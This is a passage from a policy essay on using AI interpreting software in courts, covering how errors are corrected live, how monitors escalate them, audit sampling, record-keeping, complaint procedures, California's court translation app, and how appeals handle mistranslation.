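The objection is therefore strong against monitored AI for testimony and most other courtroom dialogue. It is weaker against human release, because a draft might help an interpreter who is qualified but less experienced, or who knows the language well but not the technical subject. It hardly applies to on-screen aids, since the interpreter is already interpreting. For a court that has a qualified interpreter, the sensible order is to let that person interpret, add a colleague for long hearings, and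 offer an on-screen aid if the interpreter wants one.

Testing is still a good reason to run AI interpreting while a qualified interpreter is present. The interpreter can speak to the court as usual while the software runs silently and nobody watches its output. Afterwards, other interpreters can compare both renditions with the original to see what the court would have heard from the software. The people whose voices the system processes still have to agree to this, and the court should tell the interpreter how it will use the comparison. In NAJIT's scenario, administrators review the AI transcripts alongside measures of the interpreters' performance and never explain how they will treat the differences.

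## Correcting and disclosing errors during the hearing

After a monitor stops the software, the judge may still believe a mistranslation, such as that the witness accused somebody. Someone then has to put the correct interpretation on the record and tell everyone who heard the error. Court interpreters have long had this duty for their own mistakes.

### The duty interpreters already have

The commentary to the Supreme Court of Ohio's draft code of conduct requires interpreters to tell the court about "any error, misinterpretation, or mistranslation so that the record may be promptly corrected". California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) instructs interpreters: "Correct the record as soon as you realize you've made an error." This also covers mistakes they recognise only later. Illinois Courts' *Language Access Policy & Code of Interpreter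 Ethics* also includes a duty to report errors and other serious communication difficulties.

Interpreters must also speak up before a problem causes an error. The Ohio draft's examples include speech that is too fast or too quiet, background noise, and an exhibit the interpreter can't see. In California, an interpreter with "any reservation" about doing the job competently must disclose it immediately. Software gives no such warning, so the monitor has to report these conditions.

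Failing to disclose an interpreting error promptly can lead to a retrial. At a burglary trial at Snaresbrook Crown Court in London in April 2012, a Romanian defendant testified that the alleged victim had beaten him, but the interpreter said "bitten". According to the defence solicitor, quoted in the Law Gazette, the interpreter made the mistake on Tuesday and did not disclose it until Friday. It came out only because the prosecution asked for medical evidence of the bite mark. Oldham Chronicle's *Court trial lost in translation* (2012) reported that the judge dismissed the jury and ordered a retrial that could cost £25,000. The solicitor was sure that the court would have accepted a prompt request to clarify.

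A bite leaves a mark that a lawyer can ask about, but if the interpreter had said "pushed", cross-examination might never have exposed the error. In Ireland, a couple went to prison before winning an appeal in which translation errors played a part, according to RTÉ's *Interpreter in overturned FGM conviction worked on over 240 cases*.

### Who speaks up when the software is wrong

When an interpreter approves the AI's output before it is released, or uses AI only as an on-screen aid, the existing duty to correct and disclose errors applies because the interpreter is responsible for the words. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a person only monitors the AI. The phrase "any error" in Ohio's draft code is broad enough to include a machine's errors, but the code doesn't mention AI, and Ohio bars AI from hearings.

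In California, when an interpreter notices a colleague's mistake, the two confer off the record and agree on what to do, and the one who made the mistake corrects it. Software can't confer, and asking it to translate the same sentence again may produce a different error. The court therefore has to make the monitor responsible for both reporting the error and supplying the correct rendition, and the judge decides what to do about the error. CEPEJ's guidelines support making the court answerable for the outcome, since judicial authorities remain responsible for reliable communication whatever technology they use.

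The vendor may have a duty too. Ohio's draft code binds organisations that "administer, supervise, use, or deliver" interpreting in court cases. A state that allows AI could borrow this wording and specify how it applies to software companies. For example, a vendor that discovers that its latest version mistranslates a bail term should warn every court using that version within hours.

Other people in the room may notice an error before the monitor does. A bilingual lawyer can tell the judge, and a relative in the public seats can pass a note to the clerk. A juror should write to the judge and say nothing to the other jurors. The monitor then checks the complaint. When somebody challenges a California interpreter's rendition, the interpreter asks for a recess, researches the point, and then either corrects the record or stands by the original version. A monitor can do the same for the software's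 rendition, and may find it easier to admit the software's mistake than one of their own.

### Correcting one answer, step by step

A lawyer asks the Spanish-speaking witness from the earlier example whether the defendant threatened her. She says, "No... no me amenazó", but the software drops the negatives and the court hears "He threatened me". The monitor misses the error. The lawyer asks where she went next, and she says she went to her sister's house. The lawyer then asks whether she was afraid that he would threaten her again. She looks puzzled and asks, "¿Otra vez?" ("Again?"), and the monitor realises what has happened.

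1. **Stop.** The monitor presses the stop button and interprets personally until the correction is complete. Otherwise the software would be interpreting the discussion of its own error for the witness.
2. **Tell the judge.** "Your Honour, the interpreter asks to correct the record." California interpreters refer to themselves in the third person, which keeps their words separate from the witness's in the transcript.
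3. **State the original, the faulty rendition and the correct one.** "Asked whether the defendant threatened her, the witness said, 'No... no me amenazó.' The software said, 'He threatened me.' The correct English is, 'No... he didn't threaten me.'"
4. **Ask whether anyone acted on the error.** The judge asks both lawyers whether a question, an objection or a ruling depended on the wrong answer. Here the question about being threatened again did, so the judge strikes it. The visit to her sister's house stands, but it no longer looks like a flight from danger, and the lawyer may want to ask about it again.
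5. **Repeat the question if necessary.** This depends on what went wrong, as explained below.
6. **Log it.** The clerk notes the time of the error, the time of the correction, the three versions, who noticed, and what the judge decided.

In the third step, naming the software as the source of the wrong words protects the witness's credibility. California's sample correction is "When the witness said 'house,' they meant to say 'cottage,'" which could easily lead someone reading the transcript to conclude that the witness had misspoken and then changed her story. Reading the Spanish aloud also puts it in the transcript, which normally contains only English, so another interpreter can check the correction later.

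The monitor may not remember a witness's exact words after two more questions. If the court is recording the hearing, the clerk can play the answer back. If an objection drowned out the start of the answer, the monitor must not guess, because California interpreters may never interpret something they have not fully heard and understood. The judge then asks the witness to repeat the answer.

When the recording is clear, it is better to correct the interpretation of an answer than to ask the question again. Repeating the question produces new testimony from a witness who now knows that this answer matters. But if the software misinterpreted the question, the witness answered a different one, and the lawyer has to ask again. This would be necessary in Braun and Singureanu's example, in which a question about whether a witness had children was reduced to the single word "children".

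The monitor also has to leave the witness's own mistakes alone. California's guide tells interpreters to interpret such errors. If a witness says Tuesday when she means Thursday, the court should hear Tuesday, and the lawyers can clarify the day with her. The monitor corrects the software when its version differs from what the witness said, even if that version is closer to the truth.

### Unclear speech and failing equipment

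The witness then said, "le dijo a Chuy que tenía sesenta días para pagar", which the software translated to mean that Chuy had sixty days to pay. The Spanish doesn't specify who had sixty days, so a monitor who replaced "Chuy" with "the defendant" would also be guessing.

Under CEPEJ's Guideline 10, judges and lawyers should deal with ambiguity openly on the record and should not expect interpreters to "repair" an unclear statement. Only the original speaker can clarify it. The monitor therefore reports the ambiguity, and the judge asks the witness who had sixty days. The judge should settle unclear references, timelines and expressions like this before the hearing moves on. California's approach differs slightly, since interpreters there preserve an ambiguity if they can and ask for clarification only if they can't. Both approaches lead to the same question here, because the English sentence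 needs a subject.

Equipment can also fail in ways that affect every sentence. CEPEJ's rule on pausing the hearing applies if conditions "substantially impair" the interpreting or a person's ability to take part. In one of CEPEJ's examples, the sound briefly deteriorates while a speech-to-text interpreter is working for a hard-of-hearing party, and the court waits until it is clear again.

The guidelines leave "substantially" undefined, so a court using AI should set its own criteria for pausing. It might pause the hearing when the software falls more than ten seconds behind, when its output cuts out, or when the monitor loses the original sound. After the pause, the court has to go back to the last answer that everyone received in full, because the witness may have kept speaking before anyone noticed the problem.

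Pausing the hearing works when a bad connection causes the errors, because a human interpreter does as well as before once the sound returns. A pause helps much less when software mistranslates a clear recording. Restarting the software won't make it better at translating the witness's dialect, so the court needs a human interpreter to take over.

### Before a jury

Jurors who heard an interpreting error, such as "He threatened me," have to hear the correction just as plainly. If the monitor is certain and nobody objects, the monitor can make the correction in open court within a minute. If the lawyers dispute what the witness's Spanish meant, the judge should send the jurors out or talk to the lawyers where the jury can't hear. The jurors then hear either the agreed version or the judge's ruling. The judge should tell them that the software made the mistake and that they should not hold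 it against the witness.

Jurors can't forget an answer just because they are told to disregard it. The longer an interpreting error goes uncorrected, the more it shapes their understanding of the case. If the effect is serious, the judge may have to discharge the jury, as happened at Snaresbrook.

The Victorian trial mentioned earlier shows how much work remains when nobody corrects errors as they happen. Robbie (2026), in *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors*, reports that an Arabic-speaking woman testified against her former husband, who faced 12 charges, including seven counts of aggravated servitude. She first gave evidence through a human interpreter at a trial in November 2024. After the judge discharged that jury for unrelated reasons, the court pre-recorded her testimony for a future trial. The defence then engaged a second interpreter to review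 it, and called about 100 of the interpreting errors prejudicial.

Some of the errors added violence. In the original interpretation, the accused grabbed a metal bar and hit one of the children with it, but in the corrected version he hit the television. The defence also argued that the errors together made the woman seem "completely unaware" of what was happening, when her actual words showed some understanding.

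Justice John Champion refused to throw out all her evidence. He rejected the idea that it had to be entirely "in or out" and held that the court must assess each error separately, in context. The jury would work from an amended transcript that restored what the interpreter had omitted, marked added words for the jury to disregard, and replaced wrong renditions with agreed ones.

These three repairs correspond to the main types of error and would work equally well for a machine's output. They were possible because the court had a recording of her testimony and no jury had yet reached a verdict. They also required a second interpreter, a sample of 43 passages for the judge, and a contested ruling. The argument about cumulative effect is harder to address by correcting errors one at a time. A hundred small shifts can change how a witness comes across even if a judge would forgive each of them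 alone, so a monitor should log minor errors as well as serious ones.

### Between lawyer and client

Private conversations between lawyers and clients should normally have a human interpreter. If a court allows software to interpret one, the monitor corrects errors only in front of the lawyer and client. California interpreters may not disclose privileged communications to anyone. CEPEJ cites a similar rule for video hearings, under which interpreting must not undermine the confidentiality of defendants' communications with their lawyers.

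Suppose the lawyer says that the prosecutor has not agreed to probation, but the client hears that the prosecutor has. The monitor stops the software and gives them both the correct version, each in their own language. The lawyer then asks whether the client has decided anything based on the wrong version. If the client has already told the judge that he wants to plead guilty, the lawyer asks the judge for time to go over some advice again, without revealing what it was. The court's log should show at most that a correction was made and when. The lawyer keeps any note of the content.

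An open microphone at the defence table may pick up a whispered remark, and the software may read it to the whole courtroom in English. The monitor need only silence the system, clear the captions and tell the judge that private speech has come through. The monitor shouldn't follow the usual procedure of stating the original and the correct rendition, because that would disclose the remark twice more. The judge can then decide, with the jury out of the room, what anyone may do with the remark.

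### Which errors stop the hearing

If a monitor announced every minor error, such as a clumsy preposition, the hearing would make little progress. Constant corrections make witnesses lose their train of thought and give them extra time to think during cross-examination. They can also make a witness look unreliable, though the software made the mistakes. A lawyer whose questioning is going badly may also challenge a few renditions for tactical advantage.

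But delaying a correction also does harm, because other people rely on the wrong answer. In the example above, an error left uncorrected for two questions affected the meaning of one later answer and made another question useless. After an hour, it might have influenced a ruling and the other side's decision about which witness to call.

Illinois's guidance for bilingual court staff separates errors that threaten immediate harm from those that staff should document and report privately. The distinction is useful, but private reporting is better suited to mistakes a clerk overhears at a counter than to mistakes in a hearing. In a hearing, both sides need to know about an error in time to respond, even if the monitor doesn't interrupt.

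A court could use three levels:

- **Corrected in passing.** The error leaves the meaning, the speaker's certainty and the tone intact, as when a synthetic voice reads a full stop aloud as "Dot". The monitor logs it without stopping the hearing, and at each break both lawyers see the list.
- **Announced at once.** The error is critical or might be. It involves a negative, a number, a name, a date, a legal term, who did something, or how sure the speaker was. The monitor stops the software and follows the steps above.
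- **AI use ends for that hearing.** The software has invented content, repeated an error that the monitor has already corrected, or made a critical error that somebody acted on before the correction. The same applies if the list of minor errors shows them all pushing one way, for example by making a hesitant witness sound sure.

The lawyers should see the minor errors too, because a monitor may not know which details decide the case. A change from "the start of June" to "early June" looks harmless, but it could matter if a deadline expired on 2 June. Either lawyer, having seen the error, can ask for a full correction. Correcting critical errors "at once" should still allow the witness to finish the sentence. Under California's guide, interpreters ask to correct the record "at the first opportunity", which allows for this short delay.

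The court also has to decide how many critical errors it will tolerate even if the monitor catches each one before anyone relies on it. Suppose a hearing contains 400 utterances and the software makes a critical error in 1 of every 1,000, the rate expected from its test. A monitor who catches 60% of these errors will catch an average of 0.24 per hearing. If μ is the average number caught and the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − e^(−μ), and the chance of catching at least two is 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ). The table compares this system with one whose critical error rate is ten times higher because of the witness's dialect. All the rates are illustrative.

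| System and monitor | Average caught (μ) | AI ends if one error ends it | AI ends if two errors end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested, monitor catches 60% | 0.24 | 21% of hearings | 2% |
| Ten times worse, monitor catches 60% | 2.4 | 91% | 69% |
| Ten times worse, tired monitor catches 30% | 1.2 | 70% | 34% |

Under the two-error rule, a system that works as promised is rarely switched off, but a bad one stays in use in almost a third of hearings, and in about two-thirds if the monitor is tired. The one-error rule catches far more bad systems, but it also switches off a good one in about a fifth of hearings. This usually does little harm because the monitor is a qualified interpreter who can take over. The one-error rule is therefore better for anything that may become evidence. The two-error rule makes more sense for routine matters in which taking over would leave the monitor interpreting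 alone for too long.

A monitor who detects 60% of errors misses about two for every three they catch. So when the court stops using AI, it should also have an interpreter check the earlier testimony against the recording, preferably before the witness leaves. The person who depends on the interpreting can withdraw consent at any time, however few errors the monitor has found.

If corrections become so frequent that nobody can follow the hearing, the judge should end the use of AI. Asking the monitor to intervene less would restore the hearing's pace but leave the errors in the record.

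### What lawyers should tell the court

Sometimes a lawyer knows, or could easily find out, that a machine translated the evidence. Lee (2026) describes *AA v SOSHD*, an asylum appeal that a British immigration tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that he knew the appellant from political activities in Egypt. At the start of his evidence, YR said that somebody had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it into English.

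Judge CJ Williams then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which read like a chatbot's question to its user. When the judge asked, YR said he had written the letter himself in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT, and had his daughter compare the two versions. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to notice the offer, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter. But because a person had been involved, nobody argued that the translation method reduced the weight of the evidence.

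The case concerned a written letter, which people had time to check. The judge's remark was a criticism of the solicitors and did not create a general duty to disclose machine translation. But the judge discovered the machine translation only because of one stray sentence in the letter. If YR had deleted it, the letter would have looked like any other translation, and his first answer, that the daughter had translated it, would have stood.

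Before filing an English translation of a witness's evidence, lawyers can ask the witness exactly how it was produced. They can then tell the court which software produced the translation and who checked it, and attach the original. They can do the same for translated evidence they play or read out in a hearing, such as text messages or a recorded interview with machine-made subtitles.

Live errors create a more awkward problem for lawyers who speak both languages. A Spanish-speaking prosecutor who heard the witness deny the threat, and then quoted the software's "He threatened me" in a closing speech, would be misleading the court. It is less clear whether a defence lawyer may stay silent about an error that helps the client, because the lawyer owes loyalty to the client as well as honesty to the court. The judge can avoid most of this difficulty by ordering at the start that lawyers report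 any error they notice in the software's interpreting of open testimony, whichever side it favours.

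## Recordings, audits, complaints and appeals

Some errors get past the monitor, the lawyers and the judge. A defendant may learn of one only months later, when a new lawyer who speaks Spanish goes through the case with him. Whether that lawyer can prove the error depends on which records the court kept.

### What an English transcript leaves out

If the monitor had not noticed the error about the threat, the English-only transcript would record the witness's answer as "He threatened me", with no sign that the words came from software. The new lawyer could ask the witness what she said, but after a year she may not remember, and the prosecution could suggest that she has changed her story.

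CEPEJ's Guideline 5 notes that interpreting leaves no record unless a court makes one. It recommends audio-visual recording where the law permits it, and says any recording used for review should capture both the original speech and the interpretation. In one example, a parent who speaks English as a second language joins a family hearing by video. The recording lets an appeal court check whether the interpreter conveyed the parent's meaning, hesitation and emotion, without assuming that anything went wrong.

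Guideline 15 asks courts to document the type of interpreting and the "general technological setting", and to review their use of the technology periodically. A file note reading "AI interpreting, Spanish and English" would arguably satisfy the first part, but it wouldn't tell anyone which version of which product was running. A court that uses AI interpreting needs a fuller record:

| What to keep | What it can show later |
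|---|---|
| The original speech, with a separate channel for each microphone | What the witness said, even under an objection |
| The software's spoken output and captions, including changes to the captions | What the judge heard, or what the defendant heard in a headset |
| The software's transcript of the original speech, if it makes one | Whether the error began in recognition or translation |
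| Time stamps from a single clock | Which question an answer belonged to, and how late the rendition came |
| The product, version, settings and glossary | Whether the court had approved that version, and which other hearings used it |
| Confidence scores | Whether the system had rated the passage as doubtful |
| The monitor's stops, corrections and breaks | Whether anyone was checking at that moment |

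The original audio is the most important item to keep, because the transcript can contain the same error as the translation. If the speech recogniser dropped both negatives from "No... no me amenazó" ("No... he didn't threaten me"), the software's transcript would read "me amenazó". A bilingual reviewer with only the text would compare this with "He threatened me" and find no error.

The court also has to save the software's output, because playing the old audio to the software again may produce a different rendition. The vendor may have updated the software, or the same version may vary from one run to the next.

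Storing the recordings costs little. Compressed speech at 64 kilobits a second takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so four channels take up about 115. Ten thousand hours of four-channel recordings would take up about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

The court should keep the record for as long as somebody can still challenge the result. For a criminal conviction, this may mean until the sentence has been served, because prisoners sometimes challenge convictions years after the ordinary appeal. A conversation at a clerk's counter can also affect a case for a long time, so the court should keep the record of it until that case and any appeal are over. Deleting records after 90 days, for instance, would destroy the evidence before many people discovered an interpreting mistake.

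### Who may hear the recording

A fuller record puts more private speech at risk of disclosure. Hearings about children or domestic violence may be closed to the public, and their recordings need the same protection. Auditors should be bound by confidentiality and hear the complete recording, because redaction may remove a name or date that the software got wrong.

Lawyer-client conversations need a separate arrangement. If a court allows AI to interpret them, the system should save nothing from them to the court's record or the audit files. Deleting everything would protect the client's privacy, but the client could not prove later that the software had misinterpreted advice about a plea. A compromise is to give the defence lawyer an encrypted copy that the court and the prosecution cannot open. If the client later challenges the plea, the defence can decide whether to disclose the relevant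 part.

Conversations could also leak through the vendor. A working group of California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, rejected free consumer products for a planned translation app at service counters because their providers used people's data for marketing and product development. The group's report, *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020), recommended systems that give the court full control over whether and how conversations are stored. It noted that counter conversations aren't legally confidential but often involve private matters.

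The contract can forbid the vendor to keep the speech or train on it, as with test recordings, and to share it with others. The court should keep its own copy of the logs, because a vendor that loses the contract or closes the service has little reason to preserve them.

These terms protect only conversations that go through the approved system. In a staff survey about California's app, some respondents also used ordinary phone translators, and others said visitors brought their own. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) reports that a court office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence a restraining order packet in English and told her to complete it with Google Translate. The court would have no log of those translations.

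### A routine audit

Someone has to listen to a recording to find the errors in it. CEPEJ's Guideline 5 calls for structured evaluation of interpreters by the authority that keeps their register or by another independent body, with clear criteria that include accuracy and completeness. The same principle suits AI, so neither the vendor nor the office whose budget depends on using the product should audit it.

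Each quarter, a program could draw a random sample of utterances in every approved language and direction. Independent bilingual raters, advised by a lawyer, would mark critical errors as in the original test. They would listen to the original speech before the software's version, and would need the surrounding conversation for context. The sample should include a few utterances from each of many conversations, because errors cluster by speaker.

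The court should decide in advance what result would lead it to suspend use of the system. The table shows how often two possible rules would suspend use, assuming that the system passed its original test at 1 critical error per 1,000 utterances and that errors are independent.

| True rate of critical errors | 300 utterances, suspend at 2 errors | 600 utterances, suspend at 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
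| 1 in 1,000 (as approved) | 4% | 2% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 44% | 58% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 80% | 94% |

The smaller audit would miss a fivefold deterioration in more than half of quarters, but four such audits would catch it about 90% of the time. In about 14% of years, they would also lead to the suspension of a system that still worked as approved. A wrongful suspension means paying some interpreters' fees until a retest, a modest expense compared with the harm of leaving a bad system in use.

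The court has to apply the rule to each language separately. A statewide sample of 1,000 utterances might include 950 in Spanish and 10 in Punjabi. If reviewers find two critical errors in each of these languages and none in the others, the overall critical error rate is 0.4%, but the Punjabi rate is 20%.

Sampling doesn't work for a language with only 40 utterances in a quarter, so reviewers should check all of them. Even then, a system that makes critical errors in 1% of utterances would make none in about two-thirds of such quarters. Several courts can pool their results, as CEPEJ recommends, to detect recurring problems. For a rare language, one critical error should be enough to suspend use.

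Reviewers can also target conversations that had low confidence scores, included a repeated question or ran long. They should count these results separately, because a sample chosen for looking suspicious will overstate the usual error rate.

When an audit finds a critical error, the court should contact the person affected as well as have the software improved, because otherwise people who received wrong information are left to discover it themselves. The court can also search the logs for the same mistake in other conversations. If the software confused two terms in a conversation about a traffic fine, for example, a text search may find other instances within minutes.

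### What a complaint procedure needs

An audit examines only a sample, so people outside the sample need a way to complain. Spulak lists six things that a grievance procedure for machine translation should, at a minimum, specify. The right-hand column suggests how a court could handle each one for a conversation at a counter.

| Minimum content | A workable answer |
|---|---|
| How people can file a grievance | In their own language, in writing or through a human interpreter |
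| Who decides it | Someone outside the office that ran the software, advised by a qualified interpreter |
| What information the decision will take into account | The recording, the log and what the person did as a result |
| How people can submit evidence | They can add documents, notes or a witness's account |
| What redress is possible | A new appointment with an interpreter, a waived late fee, or a statement for the judge explaining a missed deadline |
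| How people learn the outcome | A call or letter in their language that includes the correct information |

Spulak asks how a court that used machine translation in a live setting will get a copy of the transcript. The court can get one only if the system saved it at the time, and even then staff have to find the right conversation among thousands. The clerk could hand each visitor a human-translated card that lists the date, the counter and a conversation number, and explains how to complain and how to reach an interpreter.

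The time limit for complaining should start when the person discovers the mistake. Someone who hears "17 January" instead of "7 January" will learn of the mistake only after missing the deadline. Spulak adds that people should keep their other rights, such as the right to sue or appeal, whether or not they use the complaint procedure. The person handling the complaint usually can't change a judge's order, so an urgent complaint has to reach a judge before an appeal deadline passes.

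Complaints will still reveal only a small share of errors, because most people can't tell that they received a wrong translation. CEPEJ wants complaint procedures to identify systemic problems instead of blaming individuals. This makes particular sense for software, because the clerk who operates it doesn't produce the translation.

### California's translation app

California's courts used a translation app, the CA Courts Translator, with the public for almost five years. It was for use at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres, where people without lawyers get help with forms. A clerk and a visitor spoke or typed, and each saw the other's words in translation.

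The working group behind the app tested four vendors' services on scripts of typical conversations, in English and Spanish only. The group chose not to apply courtroom standards because the app was for use outside the courtroom, where no standard existed. According to slides in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the app launched in July 2021 with more than 130 languages and dialects. It used a customised Google model for Spanish and ordinary Google Translate for the other languages.

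According to the slides, 28 courts had access to the app, but the advocates who later investigated it count at least 32 county courts. They also date the launch to about 2020, but the earliest log entries they published are from August 2021, so the council's date is probably right.

In December 2023, legal aid advocates began filing public records requests with the Judicial Council and 13 county courts. They received conversation logs, with names and some dates blacked out, and had qualified human translators retranslate selected messages. They published the results in August 2026, in comments led by the non-profit law firm California Rural Legal Assistance and two other groups.

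In the most quoted example, a visitor in January 2022 faced a $700 fine because of a late payment. A clerk was explaining the form for asking a judge to reduce a fine. The app transcribed part of the explanation as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that into Spanish. According to the log, the clerk tried again 18 seconds later, and the app correctly translated the instruction to ask the judge to reduce the fine. The visitor probably understood the main point, though the new translation also seemed to include an instruction for the visitor to cancel the late fee personally.

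Other errors were not repaired so quickly. A visitor asked for the final document in a driving under the influence (DUI) case to use in immigration proceedings. The recogniser wrote "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, and the clerk read in English that the visitor had an "IUD". The clerk asked what paperwork the visitor wanted and eventually said that the court had no cases for this person. In December 2021, another visitor typed "diguay", a phonetic spelling of DUI, to explain why getting a driver's licence would take at least three months. The app left the word untranslated, and the clerk set a deadline for bringing the licence.

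In November 2023, "no contest", a plea in which a defendant accepts a penalty without admitting guilt, was translated into Spanish as "no competition". In an exchange with a Punjabi speaker, "I do not have so much money" was translated as "I have so much money", although "I have no money" was translated correctly about half a minute later. In August 2021, the app produced "Honda navi" and "Not alive handanovic" from a visitor's speech, perhaps because it was using the wrong language. When the visitor asked why the clerk didn't understand, the clerk said "Because you don't make sense" and then "We're done."

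These examples show that serious errors happened in several languages, but not how often. The advocates chose them from the logs and do not give an error rate or say how many conversations they reviewed. Some entries, such as a run of Lao phrases that includes "Tour Thailand", may be staff trying out the app. The published logs contain only text, so the translators had to work from the recogniser's transcript. They could recognise "DIU" as a mistake because it made no sense, but they would have missed a plausible mishearing, so the true number of errors could be higher than the text suggests.

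According to the Judicial Council of California, staff were to use the app only when no other language service was reasonably available, and only for short, simple conversations. The logs and staff survey show that staff also used it for longer and more complex ones. The conversation with the Punjabi speaker was about a divorce and ran to more than 20 messages. Five of the 18 survey respondents listed legal matters among their most frequent uses of the app. San Benito's court reported using it in the "courtroom for emergency use only", although the council had designed it for use outside the courtroom.

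An expert also reviewed all the Spanish messages to help improve the app. The slides mention no such review for the other languages, for which the app relied on a general-purpose product that the working group had not tested. They also don't say that anyone used the expert's findings to contact visitors who had received wrong information. When Orange County's court used software to translate documents, it had certified translators check the text first, but it used the app at its self-help centre without that protection.

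The staff's ratings were a poor substitute for an audit, because most clerks who need a translation app can't judge whether its translation is right. Their scores for quality and accuracy ranged from 1 to 10 and averaged about 7. One respondent gave the app a 10 but said the office had not yet needed to use it. The staff's comments were more useful because they described problems a clerk can observe: the app picked up other people's voices, struggled with legal terms and made visitors repeat themselves.

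The council later arranged a more formal assessment by the National Center for State Courts, which by June 2025 had surveyed 15 people at 11 courts, held focus groups with five courts and visited three. Staff valued being able to help someone immediately when no bilingual colleague was available. They agreed that the app worked well for simple exchanges but said it had trouble with long messages, legal terms and transcribing what the public said. The survey did not measure what visitors had understood, because the respondents were clerks, managers and technical staff. The center was still developing a full training course for staff almost four years after the launch.

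California also had a complaint procedure. CalMatters' *How to ensure equal access to the law* (2019) describes a form for court users whose language needs the courts had not met. The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) reports fewer than ten language-access complaints statewide for the 2024–25 financial year, based on a survey that 54 courts answered. That figure covers human interpreters as well as the app. It could mean that few people suffered harm, but the logs suggest that harm may also go unreported. A visitor who is told the wrong thing in good Spanish has no reason to suspect an error, and one whom a clerk sends away with "We're done" may not know that a complaint form exists.

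The text log was the most effective safeguard, because without it nobody outside the courts could have found these errors. But more than two and a half years passed between the first records request and publication. If the courts had run quarterly audits and published the results, the public would have learned of the errors much sooner.

The app's services ended on 24 April 2026, according to a notice on its former website, California Courts' *CA Courts Translator*. In California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026), the groups nevertheless asked the council to suspend automated translation throughout the courts. Later that month, California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026) called for an investigation, before any court signs a contract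 for a replacement, into how courts had used the app with so little oversight. The agenda for the council's language access subcommittee meeting on 5 August had no item about the app, though members of the public could submit comments.

The advocates want a qualified human to review and approve every machine translation before it reaches a court user. This works well for forms and websites. At a counter, as with live monitoring, the reviewer could do the interpreting instead, so in practice the proposal would end the use of translation apps for live conversation. A court that rejects the proposal would at least need audio recordings, audits in every language and a way to contact court users afterwards, none of which the council's slides describe.

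### What an appeal court asks

American appeal courts usually consider whether anyone objected to the interpreting at the time. In *Valladares v. United States* (1989), a federal appeal court reasoned that a judge can solve a problem with an interpreter only after hearing about it, and that if defendants could wait until after the verdict to complain, some would stay silent in case they lost. When nobody objected, federal courts generally intervene only if the error was obvious, affected the outcome and seriously damaged the fairness of the proceedings.

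This makes sense for a defendant who can't follow the interpreter and knows it, but it works badly when an error sounds plausible, because the defendant hears a normal sentence and the lawyer sees no reason to object. A fair rule for AI interpreting would start the duty to object when the defence could reasonably have discovered the error. If the court gave the defence a bilingual recording and a list of the monitor's corrections soon after the hearing, the defence could reasonably be expected to check them.

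An appellant normally also has to show that the error could have changed the result. In *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000), the immigration authorities had disbelieved an asylum seeker from Guatemala who spoke Quiché, a Mayan language. The federal appeal court looked for three signs of incompetent interpreting: words that the interpreter had demonstrably mistranslated, answers that didn't fit the questions, and statements by the witness that he didn't understand. It found that poor interpreting had denied him a fair hearing and may have affected the result, and sent the case back. Immigration hearings follow different rules from criminal trials, but the three signs are useful in both.

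Fluent software can make errors whose only sign is the mistranslated word itself, and proving such an error requires the original speech. Suppose the software wrongly translates a witness's answer as "He threatened me." The answer fits the lawyer's question, and neither the witness nor the lawyer seems confused. An appellant who has only the English transcript has almost nothing to show the court. If the audio was kept, a qualified interpreter can quickly demonstrate the error, and the court can then consider whether the false accusation influenced the verdict.

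When a record is missing, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. In the Kansas search case, the prosecution had to prove that the driver consented, so the missing record of the trooper's questions helped the driver. On appeal, the appellant usually has to prove the error, so a missing record would help the prosecution. That would be hard to justify if the court had chosen the software and failed to keep a recording. A legislature or court could fix this by presuming an error in any disputed passage for which the court kept no original audio, unless the prosecution can show otherwise.

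Small errors are a harder problem, as the Victorian trial showed. Jaramillo (2026) writes in *What's Going On in Our Field Right Now?* that lawyers are preserving recordings, comparing transcripts and beginning to argue that minor interpreting errors can together affect a case. A log makes such a pattern easier to show. For example, if the software removed "I think" or "maybe" from 30 of a witness's answers, the defence could list each one.

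AI use could also change the analysis because courts tend to assume that a sworn, certified interpreter performed properly until someone shows otherwise. Software takes no oath, so it doesn't warrant that assumption. A court might give some weight to a good test result, but only if the record proves that the result applies to the hearing in question.

Audit results could also become evidence. If audits show that a version of the system makes a critical error in 1 of every 100 utterances, testimony of 400 utterances has about a 98% chance of containing at least one such error, assuming errors are independent. This is weak evidence for overturning a conviction, because it doesn't identify the error or show that it influenced the verdict, but it is a strong argument for giving the defence the recording and paying for an independent interpreter to review it.

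Where the law requires a qualified person to interpret under oath, a defendant who did not waive that right might argue on appeal that a court that used AI instead provided no interpreter at all. The defendant might then not have to identify a mistranslation.

### Who is answerable

Jaramillo asks who is responsible when AI gets the meaning wrong. An appeal can give the defendant a new hearing, but it doesn't compensate them for the months in jail or establish who has to fix the system.

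The court is the natural body to answer to the person harmed, because it owed that person language access and chose the software. Spulak warns that careless, widespread use could violate people's rights and expose courts to legal liability. Getting compensation from a court may still be difficult, because American judges are generally immune from damages for their judicial decisions. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court also held that private parties can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, and mistranslations are usually accidental.

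The legal position may change once a court knows about the errors. The advocates' letter cites *Almendares v. Palmer* (2003), in which a federal court in Ohio held that a food stamp programme's failure to provide bilingual materials could amount to intentional discrimination. A court that keeps using software after its own audit found serious errors in Punjabi would struggle to argue that later errors were unintentional. The advocates also rely on a California statute that guarantees "full and equal access" to state-funded programmes, and argue that the courts' language failures are discriminatory.

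An audit can create evidence against the court that commissioned it, so some courts may prefer not to commission one. Audits therefore need to be a condition of using the software, and their results need to be published.

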